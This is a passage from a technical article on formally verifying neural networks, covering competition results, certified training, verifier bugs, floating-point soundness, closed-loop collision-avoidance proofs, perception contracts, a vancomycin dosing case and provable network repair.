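| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
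| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Generated car images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is by far the largest network in the table, and the winner proved all 18 properties. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, which barely affects most neurons, so few ReLUs need splitting. Others let every pixel vary, and for those the size of the permitted change matters more than the number of pixels.

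The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner could not settle 77 of the queries about them. Transformers multiply computed values together and use smooth functions as well as ReLUs, and the products and smooth functions are harder to enclose between straight lines. The proposers had also removed the queries that a simple method could prove. The queries allowed each colour value to change by one level out of 255, which nobody would notice, and the two networks classify only about 60% of the test images correctly even without changes.

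A verifier can also have a high success rate because the property it checks is very weak. In the MetaRoom benchmark, networks identify objects in a room while the camera moves. The winning verifier settled 99 of 100 queries, 93 of them by proof, but the camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. For a robot driving around the room, such a proof gives little assurance that the network will correctly identify the object in the next image.

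### Training a network to be provable

Certified training makes networks easier to verify by including a verifier's bounds in the loss function. For each training image, it passes the whole box of permitted changes through the network, usually with interval arithmetic, to get a range for each output score. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss for the worst scores those ranges allow. Training therefore penalises a network for loose bounds, even when its actual outputs are correct.

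The small network y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) illustrates the benefit and the drawback of certified training. Its interval bound of 1 was too loose to prove y ≤ 0.6. Certified training might reduce the weight on the first ReLU from 1 to 0.6, which would bring the interval bound down to 0.6 and prove the property without any splitting. But the output would then peak at 0.3 instead of 0.5, so the network would lose some of its range to satisfy a crude calculation. For this reason, developers often mix the worst-case loss with an ordinary one.

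Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers in this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness queries for each. Ladner and colleagues reproduce his results. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness.

| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
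|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Ordinary networks sort CIFAR-10's small colour photographs into ten classes with well over 90% accuracy. Requiring robustness at a radius of 8/255 reduced accuracy to 57%, and the verifier could prove robustness for only about a third of the images. A detector with these results would be of little use to a car maker, even with the proofs.

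Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each, or almost 35 days of computing altogether. These timeouts can obscure which of two networks is better. At a radius of 2/255, the standard network has a certified accuracy of 66%, against 60% for the wide network. But if the property held in every query that timed out, the figures would be 72.6% and 74.6%. Kaulen concluded that verification is becoming a major bottleneck for certified training, because a network that is robust but too slow to verify offers no guarantee.

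### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier is a large program, and any of its components may contain a bug. The competition's count of incorrect results includes violations reported without a valid counterexample. These are less dangerous than false proofs because they only lead an engineer to look for a fault that may not exist.

Agate, an unfinished tool by one developer, had the most incorrect results, at 955. He traced invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out, so many of the violations may have been real. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results, 86 of them on the text-safety benchmark. nnenum had 58, including 54 on the same benchmark. The published totals do not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples.

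α,β-CROWN gave only one incorrect result, on SoundnessBench, a benchmark that α,β-CROWN's own developers had proposed to expose errors in verifiers. The tool answered 59 of the 60 queries correctly, but the 150-point penalty for its error put it behind Vibecheck, which answered 53.

These counts probably miss some false proofs. The organisers can penalise a proof only when another tool supplies a valid counterexample, so a false proof earns 10 points if no other tool finds a counterexample. This makes ACT's results on the vision transformer benchmark hard to judge. The tool, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 queries, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's proposers had removed most queries with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's method may suit transformers particularly well, but the tool also had ten incorrect results on other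 benchmarks.

Agreement with other tools is weak evidence that a program proves what it reports. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the extreme values, and reports that the property holds if those values do not violate it. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound, yet the organisers counted 204 of them as correct and found only two incorrect results among all its answers.

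### Real numbers and rounded ones

Even a verifier without bugs may prove a property of a different function from the one the computer runs, because its proof usually assumes exact arithmetic. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In the common 32-bit format, computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because the format cannot hold 2²⁴ + 1, but subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in parallel, and the order may change between runs.

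A verifier can protect its own calculations from rounding errors by using exact fractions, or by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but neither method accounts for rounding errors when the network itself runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network and still approve a network that violates the property when it runs on a particular computer. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They designed their networks to deceive verifiers, so the danger is greatest when a developer receives a network from someone untrustworthy.

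Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. The experiments used a fast test of robustness based on the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest amount by which the gap between two output scores can change per unit of distance in the input. If the winning score leads another by m, and the input moves by at most ε, the other score cannot overtake it as long as

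m > Lε.

If the lead is 2, the constant is 5 and the radius is 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so that rival cannot overtake the answer. The program under test did this check in exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified its code. Murray still found false certificates for three image classifiers, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. A search through ordinary image values found none at the usual radii, from 0.141 to 0.3.

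Murray then altered the weights to make rounding errors much larger. The three networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the real-number certificates barely changed. But the search now found false certificates for 24, 204 and 370 test images at the usual radii, and it may have missed others. Together, the results suggest that rounding seldom matters for an honestly trained network with a comfortable lead, but that a real-number proof cannot show whether a network meets those conditions.

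Rounding also affects counterexamples. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some inputs violated a property on the entrant's hardware but not on the machine used for checking, so they scored the contest twice. They counted 62 incorrect results from three tools when they required an exact violation. When they also accepted counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to a millionth, the count rose to 495 from five tools, because each additional counterexample could make another tool's proof count as incorrect. SobolBox accounted for most of the incorrect results in both counts.

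### Ways to check a verdict

The organisers tightened the rules for 2026, requiring a counterexample's input to satisfy the property's input condition exactly, because any tolerance there would enlarge the input set and change the question. They run the network on this input in a fixed software environment. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample counts as correct and can discredit a proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool receives its points but no tool loses any. This procedure makes the scoring repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is itself subject to rounding, so the verdict on a borderline case can still differ between machines.

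Benchmarks with known answers can catch a false proof even when every tool makes the same mistake. One converts 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks. Four tools, including the top two, answered all 100 correctly, while SuperSimple got 14 wrong. SoundnessBench uses networks with hidden counterexamples that gradient searches are unlikely to find. So far, the organisers have only proposed using known answers in scoring. A verifier that passes on these artificial networks may still fail on other kinds.

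Machine-checkable proofs would remove much of the need to trust the verifier. With each verdict, the verifier would record how it split the problem and which slopes and multipliers gave the bound in each case. A much simpler program could then confirm that the cases cover the whole input set and recompute each bound. It would not have to search for good splits or multipliers, which takes most of the work and the complicated code. A proof that passes this check is equally trustworthy whether AI or a person wrote the verifier. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs for "holds" verdicts a longer-term goal, so the 1,982 "holds" verdicts that won the 2026 contest did not have to come with checkable proofs. A checker that assumes real-number arithmetic would also not solve the rounding problem.

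Murray accounts for rounding by adding a term to the robustness test. The lead must now exceed Lε + d, where d is an upper bound on how much rounding can distort the gap anywhere within the radius. Fewer inputs pass, but the new test rejected every certificate that the earlier search had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per input. Certified accuracy fell only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measurements made before deployment recovered most of the loss. ERAN, the only other public verifier Murray knew of that handles rounding on networks of this size, lost most of its certificates on most of the models when it accounted for 32-bit rounding.

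Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the certifier that ran the experiments is a separate program without such a proof. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, on hardware that follows the standard rounding rules. Szász and colleagues mention another option, running the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where every number has the same number of digits after the point and the rounding error has a known limit. The developer then changes how the network runs so that the proof doesn't have to cover every way a computer might round.

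## From a property of the network to the safety of the system

A verifier's proof covers a single run of a network, and researchers call it an open-loop proof. But an aircraft in an encounter runs its networks once a second, and each advisory changes the next input. To find out whether two aircraft can collide, an engineer has to analyse how the closed loop, meaning the network and the vehicle it steers, behaves over time.

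Open-loop results are a poor guide to collisions. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) estimates how much of an input set violates a property. For one ACAS Xu network, it finds a violation rate of at least 2.35% for property 2, but that property turned out to forbid acceptable behaviour. Proofs of property 3 are no more informative, because property 3 requires a turn only about a second before impact.

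### Working backwards from a collision

The ACAS Xu networks are meant to prevent collisions, and Bak and Tran set out to prove that they do. They chose assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the ownship immediately turns at exactly the advised rate, both aircraft hold their speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. Real encounters are harder, so a system that fails under these assumptions is unlikely to be safe in practice.

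In their analysis, a collision (usually called a near mid-air collision) means the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally while they have no vertical separation. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system gives no turn advisories. The ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200.

Bak and Tran do not analyse the ReLUs at all. They add a step that rounds the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before they reach the network. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, and a computer can run it on each of them. The procedure has five steps:

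1. Divide all the collision states into cells. The first grid used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. With five possible previous advisories, and the aircraft either staying level with each other or closing vertically, this gave 1,267,200 cells.
2. Take a cell and an advisory that the ownship might have been following, and calculate where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier. The turn rate is fixed during that second, so the answer is exact and requires only a matrix multiplication.
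3. Run the network on every grid point in that earlier region. Keep the points where it gives the advisory in question and drop the others, because the ownship would have done something else there. Since the advisory before that one determines which network runs, repeat this for all five possibilities.
4. Go back another second, and continue. If every branch dies out, no path leads to the cell. If a branch reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, the rounded system can collide.
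5. Replay the encounter without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is real. If they don't, make the grid finer and start again.

Bak and Tran proved that this process ends either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a collision in the original one. A collision is a failure of the original networks, but a proof covers only a system that includes the rounding step. A manufacturer could install that step in the aircraft so that the proof applies to the equipment in use, though this would usually make the advisories slightly worse.

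### The collisions they found

The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. Four of the cases show how varied the failures are.

| Ownship, feet per second | Intruder, feet per second | What happens | Final separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the ownship is too slow to get away | 309 feet |
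| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship is already clear of the intruder's path, and the system turns it back | 254 feet |
| 964 | 1,198 | The system keeps advising right turns until the aircraft meet, 75 seconds after the start | 499 feet |
| 111 | 390 | The advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision | under 500 feet |

The first case may require a longer range more than a better network. The second is the most worrying, because the aircraft would have missed each other without the system. Simulation studies usually compare the number of collisions with and without a system, and a system can do well on that comparison while causing some collisions itself. In the third case, the aircraft are only about a foot and a half inside the 500-foot limit.

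The fourth probably comes from how the input represents the intruder's direction. When the intruder is directly behind the ownship, a tiny movement can change its angle from −180 to 180 degrees. The direction barely changes, but the network receives a completely different number, and in this case the advice changed at that moment. HCAS, the open-source imitation of the system, uses position coordinates as inputs, which have no such jump.

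These collisions are rare in random simulations. Bak and Tran also simulated 150 million random encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, and about one in 88,000 ended in a collision. When the aircraft also moved towards each other vertically, the rate fell to about one in 21 million. The simulations drew speeds and directions uniformly, so neither rate is an estimate of the risk in real traffic. They also missed collisions at high speeds. The ownship never flew faster than 452 feet per second in the same-altitude collisions they produced, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

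Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the ownship restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They used a finer grid, checked 3.7 million cells in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe. Extending the range down to 950 feet per second produced another collision, the third in the table, so the safe range starts at about 590 knots, a speed few unmanned aircraft reach.

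Even within that range, the proof has a gap because Bak and Tran checked the separation only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran note that established methods could extend the analysis to every moment between checks by enlarging the set of collision states.

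An earlier analysis of HCAS worked forwards from the starting states and took 227 processor hours, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. Bak and Tran's method took 61 seconds for the same speeds, although their networks were larger. This comparison somewhat overstates their method's advantage, because the earlier one can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and slow pilots.

### Proofs without a time limit

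One car may follow another for hours, far longer than the few minutes an encounter between aircraft lasts. Methods that track a vehicle forward usually enclose its possible positions in a slightly larger set at every step, and the excess accumulates until the set is too large for the method to prove anything. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) avoids this by induction, using differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proving statements about programs that control moving objects.

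A simplified car shows the idea. The car is p metres from a wall, and its controller picks a velocity v, negative when the car approaches the wall, at least once every T seconds. The car must never reach the wall, so p must stay positive. Suppose the controller always obeys the rule

p + Tv > 0.

The car is then still short of the wall when the controller next decides, so the same reasoning applies again, and it continues to apply however long the drive lasts. A network N that chooses the velocity is therefore safe for ever if

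for every p > 0, p + T × N(p) > 0.

This is a property of a single run, which an ordinary verifier can check. With T = 0.5 seconds, a network that computes N(p) = −p satisfies it, because the car covers at most half the remaining distance before the next decision. With T = 1 second, the car reaches the wall under the same network.

For aircraft, the rule contains squared terms and many combinations of "and" and "or", which most verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues enclosed the curves between straight lines, passed the resulting questions to an existing verifier, and checked each apparent counterexample against the exact formula. Their method produced 19,000 separate questions about the collision avoidance networks, whereas naive rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

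They applied it to VCAS, the vertical counterpart of HCAS, whose networks have 270 ReLUs each and advise a pilot to climb or descend. The analysis covered intruders in level flight, up to 8,000 feet above or below and between 6 and 40 seconds away.

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | – |
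| Descend, 1,500 feet per minute | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb, 1,500 | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent, 1,500 | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb, 1,500 | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent, 2,500 | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb, 2,500 | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the pilot is already climbing on the system's advice when the network's advisory switches to a descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The tool lists every unsafe region, so the results could guide retraining.

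"Safe" has a narrow meaning in this table. The analysis ignored the advisory "clear of conflict", so it would not detect a network that fails to warn when it should. When Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend, a partial search also found counterexamples for the two cases listed as safe.

In a follow-up paper, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied the method to a car in a single highway lane with another car ahead or behind. They proved that any controller that follows their rule avoids a collision on a trip of any length, even if reaction time and braking power vary within stated limits. They then checked two networks trained in a simulator and found numerous counterexamples. This was partly because the simulator and the written specification disagreed, although both came from the same case study,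 so the networks were trained under conditions that did not match the specification.

### Cameras and the missing definition

These proofs rely on ranges of distance and speed, but no such ranges define a pedestrian in a camera image. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) describes how a pedestrian's appearance changes with clothing, viewpoint and whatever hides part of the body. It also notes that image collections cannot realistically include scenes in which the recording car is about to hit someone. Researchers therefore verify other properties as substitutes for the one they want.

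The simplest substitute is to prove local robustness around one photograph, but that proof does not cover the next photograph. If a pedestrian in a white shirt steps to the side, some pixels may change from 0.1 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. That change is about 25 times the largest radius (8/255) in the certified-training results from the 2026 competition.

A network that generates images can also stand in for the camera, as in the competition's car-image benchmark. Such a generative model takes the vehicle's state and a few extra numbers, called latents, which account for differences between images taken in the same state. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applied this approach to an aircraft taxiing along a runway. The aircraft's state consists of two numbers, its distance from the centreline and its heading error. A network estimates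 both from a 128-pixel image taken by a wing-mounted camera, and a simple rule uses these estimates to steer the aircraft.

Together, the two networks have only four inputs, two state variables and two latent variables. For any small range of positions and headings, a verifier can bound the steering command over every image the model can produce. The equations of motion then give the possible positions a moment later. Repeating this shows whether the aircraft can leave the runway.

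The drawback is that the proof covers only a network imitating a generative model, which was itself trained on runway images from a flight simulator. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) explains that the earlier team reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, and then replaced the generative model with this smaller network.

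Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, studied a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting states, with distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. In the version with greyscale images, a previous method had left 38% of the cells undecided. Their method decided all 10,000 in 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, proving 6,536 safe and finding a crash in 3,464.

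Most of the crashes would have happened with any controller, so their number overstates this controller's faults. In the car's model, full braking reduces the speed by 7.93 metres per second every second, so stopping from a speed v takes about v²/15.86 metres. Almost a third of the starting states are closer to the obstacle than that.

For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues trained a new generative model whose latent variables represent physical conditions such as lighting, so they can state which conditions a proof covers. It reproduced unseen frames much more faithfully than the previous model, scoring 0.82 instead of 0.49 on structural similarity, a measure on which 1 means identical. In 550 hours they proved 4,677 cells safe and found crashes in 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining cells had not yet been analysed.

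To get this far, they also replaced the network that estimates distance with a type that is easier to verify. The original type, at full size, had an average error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 for the replacement. But in about ten hours the verifier could prove only 10 cells with the original, compared with 120 with the replacement. Choosing a network because it is easier to verify may therefore make the car worse at judging distances.

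Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to a real camera, and that they trained and tested it on simulated frames. The images also vary only in distance and conditions. A proof about these images does not show whether the network would recognise a person pushing a bicycle across the road.

### Contracts on perception error

Engineers can leave the images out of the proof by assuming that the perception network's estimate is never wrong by more than a stated amount, then proving that the vehicle is safe whenever this holds. This assumption is called a perception contract. *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024) cites *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a set of case studies on automatic landing.

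The example of the car and the wall shows what a contract changes. Suppose the camera's estimate of the distance can be wrong by up to one metre. When the car is half a metre from the wall, the estimate may then be 1.5 metres. If the network outputs −q for an estimate q, the car moves towards the wall at 1.5 metres per second and hits it before the next decision. A network that computes −ReLU(q − 1) subtracts the possible error first, so the car never approaches faster than p metres per second, where p is the true distance in metres. With T = 0.5, it covers at most half that distance before the next decision, and the proof holds again.

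The contract remains unproved. The average error of 0.38 metres in the braking study cannot serve as one, because a contract limits the largest error. Tests can estimate how often the error exceeds that limit, but even a rate of one image per million would mean a violation about every 14 hours of driving in a car that processes 20 images a second. Some violations would be harmless, since a single bad estimate may not last long enough to matter, but showing that dangerous ones are rare enough raises the difficulties of testing again.

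### Diagnosis and treatment

In medicine, local robustness is a weak substitute for what a doctor wants to know. Suppose a verifier proves that a network's reading of one chest X-ray cannot change when each pixel changes by up to 8/255, or about 0.03. A 10% drop in contrast, an ordinary difference between two hospitals' machines, would turn a pixel of 0.8 into 0.72, which is more than twice the change the proof covers. Almost all the changes it does cover are fine speckle that no X-ray machine would produce.

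A property closer to clinical variation would change the whole image at once. If x₀ is the original image, the verifier could consider every image

a × x₀ + b, with a between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between −0.05 and 0.05.

Here a changes the contrast and b the brightness. A linear layer in front of the original network can compute the image from a and b, so the combined network has only two inputs. A proof would show that such changes do not alter the diagnosis for this patient, though the diagnosis could still be wrong. Such a proof also would not have revealed that the pneumonia network relied on recognising hospitals.

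Treatment is easier to specify than diagnosis when a few measurements describe the patient. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) verified a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Every 12 hours, the network chooses a dose based on this concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

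The proof resembles the one for the car. In the patient model, the concentration rises after a dose, peaks and falls, and the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. If c is the present concentration, C the safe limit and k the rise per unit of drug, the network must satisfy

c + k × N(c) ≤ C.

If the concentration limit is 20 milligrams per litre, the patient is at 12, and each milligram of drug adds at most 0.02, the largest permitted dose is 400 milligrams. Each dose comes only after the previous one has peaked, so the concentration stays within the limit and the same reasoning applies to the next dose. A network verifier checks that the network keeps each dose within this bound, and Rocq, the program Murray also used, checks that the bound implies safety for any number of doses.

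The guarantee sets only an upper limit, so a network that never gave any drug would satisfy it, even though the patient could die of the infection. The researchers trained the network on synthetic data and used a model that treats the body as a single container. Their equation describes a drug taken by mouth, but hospitals normally give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections. The factor k depends on how fast the patient's kidneys remove the drug, which can change during treatment, partly because vancomycin can harm the kidneys.

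### The objection that proofs cover only what people can write down

Critics of formal verification can accept every theorem here and still doubt its value, because a proof covers only a requirement that somebody thought of and managed to state. Many fatal failures involve something nobody stated. For example, a property written by Uber's engineers would probably have left out people crossing the road outside a crosswalk, as their software did.

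The objection is much stronger for cameras than for collision avoidance. "Stay at least 500 feet apart" is short and captures most of what people want from an ACAS Xu network in an emergency. The assumptions around it, such as an intruder that flies straight, are unrealistic but explicit, and researchers can relax them one at a time. For a camera, the hard part is establishing that the network correctly identifies what is there. A proof that uses a generative model depends on how faithful that model is, and a proof that uses a contract depends on how large the network's error is. Neither approach establishes that the network sees correctly, so most of the evidence still has to come from testing.

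Defenders can fairly reply that the objection applies to proofs, not counterexamples. Bak and Tran found the second collision in their table while trying to prove the system safe, and it shows a dangerous flaw in the networks whatever else their specification left out. Prebet and colleagues similarly discovered the conflict between the simulator and the specification because they had to state precisely what the car was supposed to do.

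Writing down the assumptions also lets a separate program monitor them while the system runs. If the intruder turns, the program can detect that the proof no longer applies. It can do this only for quantities that the sensors measure correctly, so monitoring again works better for aircraft that report their positions than for cars that must find a pedestrian in an image.

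## Repairing a network with a guarantee

After a test or a verifier finds counterexamples, the next step is to change the network so that it handles them correctly. Ordinary retraining does not guarantee this, even for counterexamples added to the training data. Since 2020, researchers have published several methods that provide this guarantee. They differ mainly in what they change and which inputs the guarantee covers.

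### The smallest change that works

The inputs that a repair must correct form the repair set S. Let θ be the list of all weights and biases in the network N, δ the change to them, and F(x) the right answer for an input x. Refaeli and Katz define the minimal modification problem for classifiers as follows:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to arg max N_θ+δ(x) = F(x) for every x in S.

For other networks, linear conditions on the outputs, such as "the first output lies between 3 and 5", replace the arg max.

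The size ‖δ‖ is usually either the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the individual changes, or the L∞ norm, which is the largest of them. The choice greatly affects the repair. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) changed a digit classifier's answer on a single image by altering only its output layer, which has 1,500 weights. In one example, minimising the L∞ norm moved almost every weight by up to 0.32, while minimising the L1 norm moved a single weight by about 35.

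Researchers look for a small change to the weights because the network is mostly right, and they hope a small change will preserve most of its behaviour. The definition does not guarantee this, because its conditions apply only to inputs in S.

The repair set can be a finite list of points or include whole regions, each with infinitely many inputs. Repairing a region makes a property true for every input in it, whereas repairing only some points in the region may leave faulty inputs between them.

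Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, set out four requirements. A repair should make the network correct on the whole repair set (efficacy), fix similar errors elsewhere (generalisation), leave the answers to dissimilar inputs unchanged (locality), and not take too long (efficiency). Most guarantees cover only efficacy, so researchers estimate generalisation and locality from samples. A common measure of lost locality is drawdown, the fall in accuracy on inputs unlike the repair set. Drawdown can miss regressions, which are inputs the network got right before the repair and gets wrong afterwards. If a repair breaks 50 answers on these dissimilar inputs and corrects 50 others, the drawdown is zero.

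### A repair by hand

The small network used earlier to explain verifiers is also small enough to repair by hand. It computes

y = a ReLU(x) + b ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1,

with a = 1 and b = −2. It violates the property y ≤ 0.4, because its output at x = 0.5 is 0.5.

At x = 0.5 the second ReLU is zero, so y = 0.5a, and the property requires a to be at most 0.8. Lowering a from 1 to 0.8 is the smallest change to the output weights that corrects the output at this point, but it also changes the output for every other positive x. At x = 1, where y = a + 0.5b, the output falls from 0 to −0.2, and it becomes negative for every x above about 0.83. The original network never gave a negative output in this range, so if negative outputs are errors, the repair has caused regressions.

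Adding the requirement y ≥ 0 at x = 1 prevents this. The two conditions are

0.5a ≤ 0.4 and a + 0.5b ≥ 0,

and the smallest change that meets both gives a = 0.8 and b = −1.6. The conditions are linear in a and b because neither weight influences whether a ReLU is on. Finding the smallest change to an output layer is therefore a linear program.

These two conditions happen to correct the whole input range. The network's creases are at x = 0 and x = 0.5, and changing a and b doesn't move them. The output is therefore still a straight line from −1 to 0, from 0 to 0.5, and from 0.5 to 1, and each line stays between 0 and 0.4 if both its ends do.

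A change to an earlier layer can move the creases. Suppose an engineer leaves a = 1 and b = −2 and changes the second neuron's bias from −0.5 to −0.45. The output at x = 0.5 is then 0.5 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.4, as required. This change is only a quarter of the 0.2 change to a, but the repair is worse because the peak has moved to x = 0.45, where the output is 0.45, which is still too high. If a verifier reports this new peak and the engineer again makes the smallest change that corrects the output there, the bias becomes −0.425, then −0.4125, and so on. Each repair only halves the remaining error, so repeating the process never removes it completely.

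### Searching for weights with a verifier

Goldberger and colleagues reversed a verifier's usual task by fixing the input and searching for weights. If only one layer may change, the layers before it produce the same output for that input. The changes to the layer's weights can then be the inputs of a new network, which ends with the remaining layers of the old one. The verifier determines whether any changes up to a given size produce the right answer, and repeated queries narrow down the smallest size that works.

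Handling several faulty inputs requires a copy of this network for each one, all with the same weight changes. Each copy adds more ReLUs, so the query quickly becomes harder to solve. Changing the output layer is much easier because no ReLUs come after it. When the size of the change is measured in the L∞ norm, the search reduces to a linear program.

With a sound and complete verifier, this method finds the smallest change to the chosen layer, within a small tolerance. The guarantee covers only the listed points. To make a property hold for all its inputs, Goldberger and colleagues put the method in a loop. They verify the network, add any counterexample to the list, repair the network for every listed point, and verify again. If the loop stops, the property holds for all its inputs, but it may never stop, as the repeated changes to the bias illustrate.

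Even a minimal change can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. The digit classifier's creators had trained it to give wrong labels to 100 secret images, so that they could recognise stolen copies. Making it change those labels is mathematically the same task as repair. The smallest L∞ change for one image reduced accuracy from 97% to 87% on average. For five images it fell to 59%, and for all 100 to about 5%, which is worse than guessing. Ordinary errors may be easier to correct, since nobody has trained the network to keep them.

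Refaeli and Katz extended the approach to several layers in 3M-DNN, a program that splits the network in two at a hidden layer and proposes new values for the neurons there. It then solves a single-layer problem for each part, so that the first part produces the proposed values and the second turns them into the right answer. The most successful version starts from the neurons' original values, tries small steps in each direction, takes the one that requires the smallest change to the network, and repeats until time runs out. Any repair it returns is correct on the repair set but may not be the smallest possible.

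The worked example is a network with one input and two outputs. For an input of 1, the outputs are 11 and −11, but the second should exceed the first by at least 0.1. The smallest single-layer repair changes one output weight from 1 to −1.21, for an L1 change of 2.21. The two-layer repair first makes a change of 0.01 in an early layer, which removes a tiny value that later weights magnify a thousandfold. It then changes an output weight by 2.1, for a total of 2.11.

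Both repairs reverse the network's answer on all positive inputs. The network has no biases, so scaling a positive input scales both outputs by the same factor, and the network gives the same answer at every positive input as it does at 1. Refaeli and Katz prefer the second repair because they expect a smaller change to affect the network less, although it has no such advantage in this example.

Changing two layers instead of one also had a tiny measured benefit. Over 2,000 repairs, each for one image of a digit, in a network with six hidden layers of 20 neurons, the largest weight change averaged 0.0305 with two layers and 0.0307 with one. Accuracy after repair averaged 93.97% with two layers and 93.94% with one. The single-layer method usually finished within a minute, while the two-layer search took longer and had a limit of 1,000 seconds. The single-layer method could change only the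 final layer, so the trial does not show whether changing a different single layer would have done better than changing two. The one attempt to change three layers found only a much larger repair, with a change of 0.25.

### Separating the switches from the values

These searches are slow because adjusting a weight in a hidden layer changes the values that pass through the network and can also switch ReLUs on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool, PRDNN, separates these effects by making two copies of the network. The first copy never changes and only determines which ReLUs are on for a given input. The second computes the output, using the first copy's on-off pattern instead of its own.

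A repair changes one layer of the second copy. Whichever layer is chosen, its weights no longer control any switches, so the output for a given input is a linear function of those weights. A linear program then either finds the smallest change that works or proves that no change to this layer can. The method can also repair networks with smooth activation functions at individual points. The second copy replaces each curve with its tangent line at the value computed by the first copy.

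The tool can repair whole regions of inputs in a ReLU network because the repair does not move the creases between the network's linear pieces. These creases divide a region into pieces, and if the output is correct at every corner of a piece, it is correct throughout that piece. The tool therefore lists all the corners and repairs them as points.

The repaired function can have sudden jumps. In the small network, suppose the second neuron's bias changes to −0.45 in the second copy only. The neuron still switches on at x = 0.5, but it now starts at 0.05 instead of 0, so the network's output drops from 0.5 to 0.4. The tool therefore has to check each crease from both sides. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, list this discontinuity as a weakness of the method. The repaired network also has twice as many parameters, and because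 it is no longer an ordinary ReLU network, existing verifiers can't read it without adaptation.

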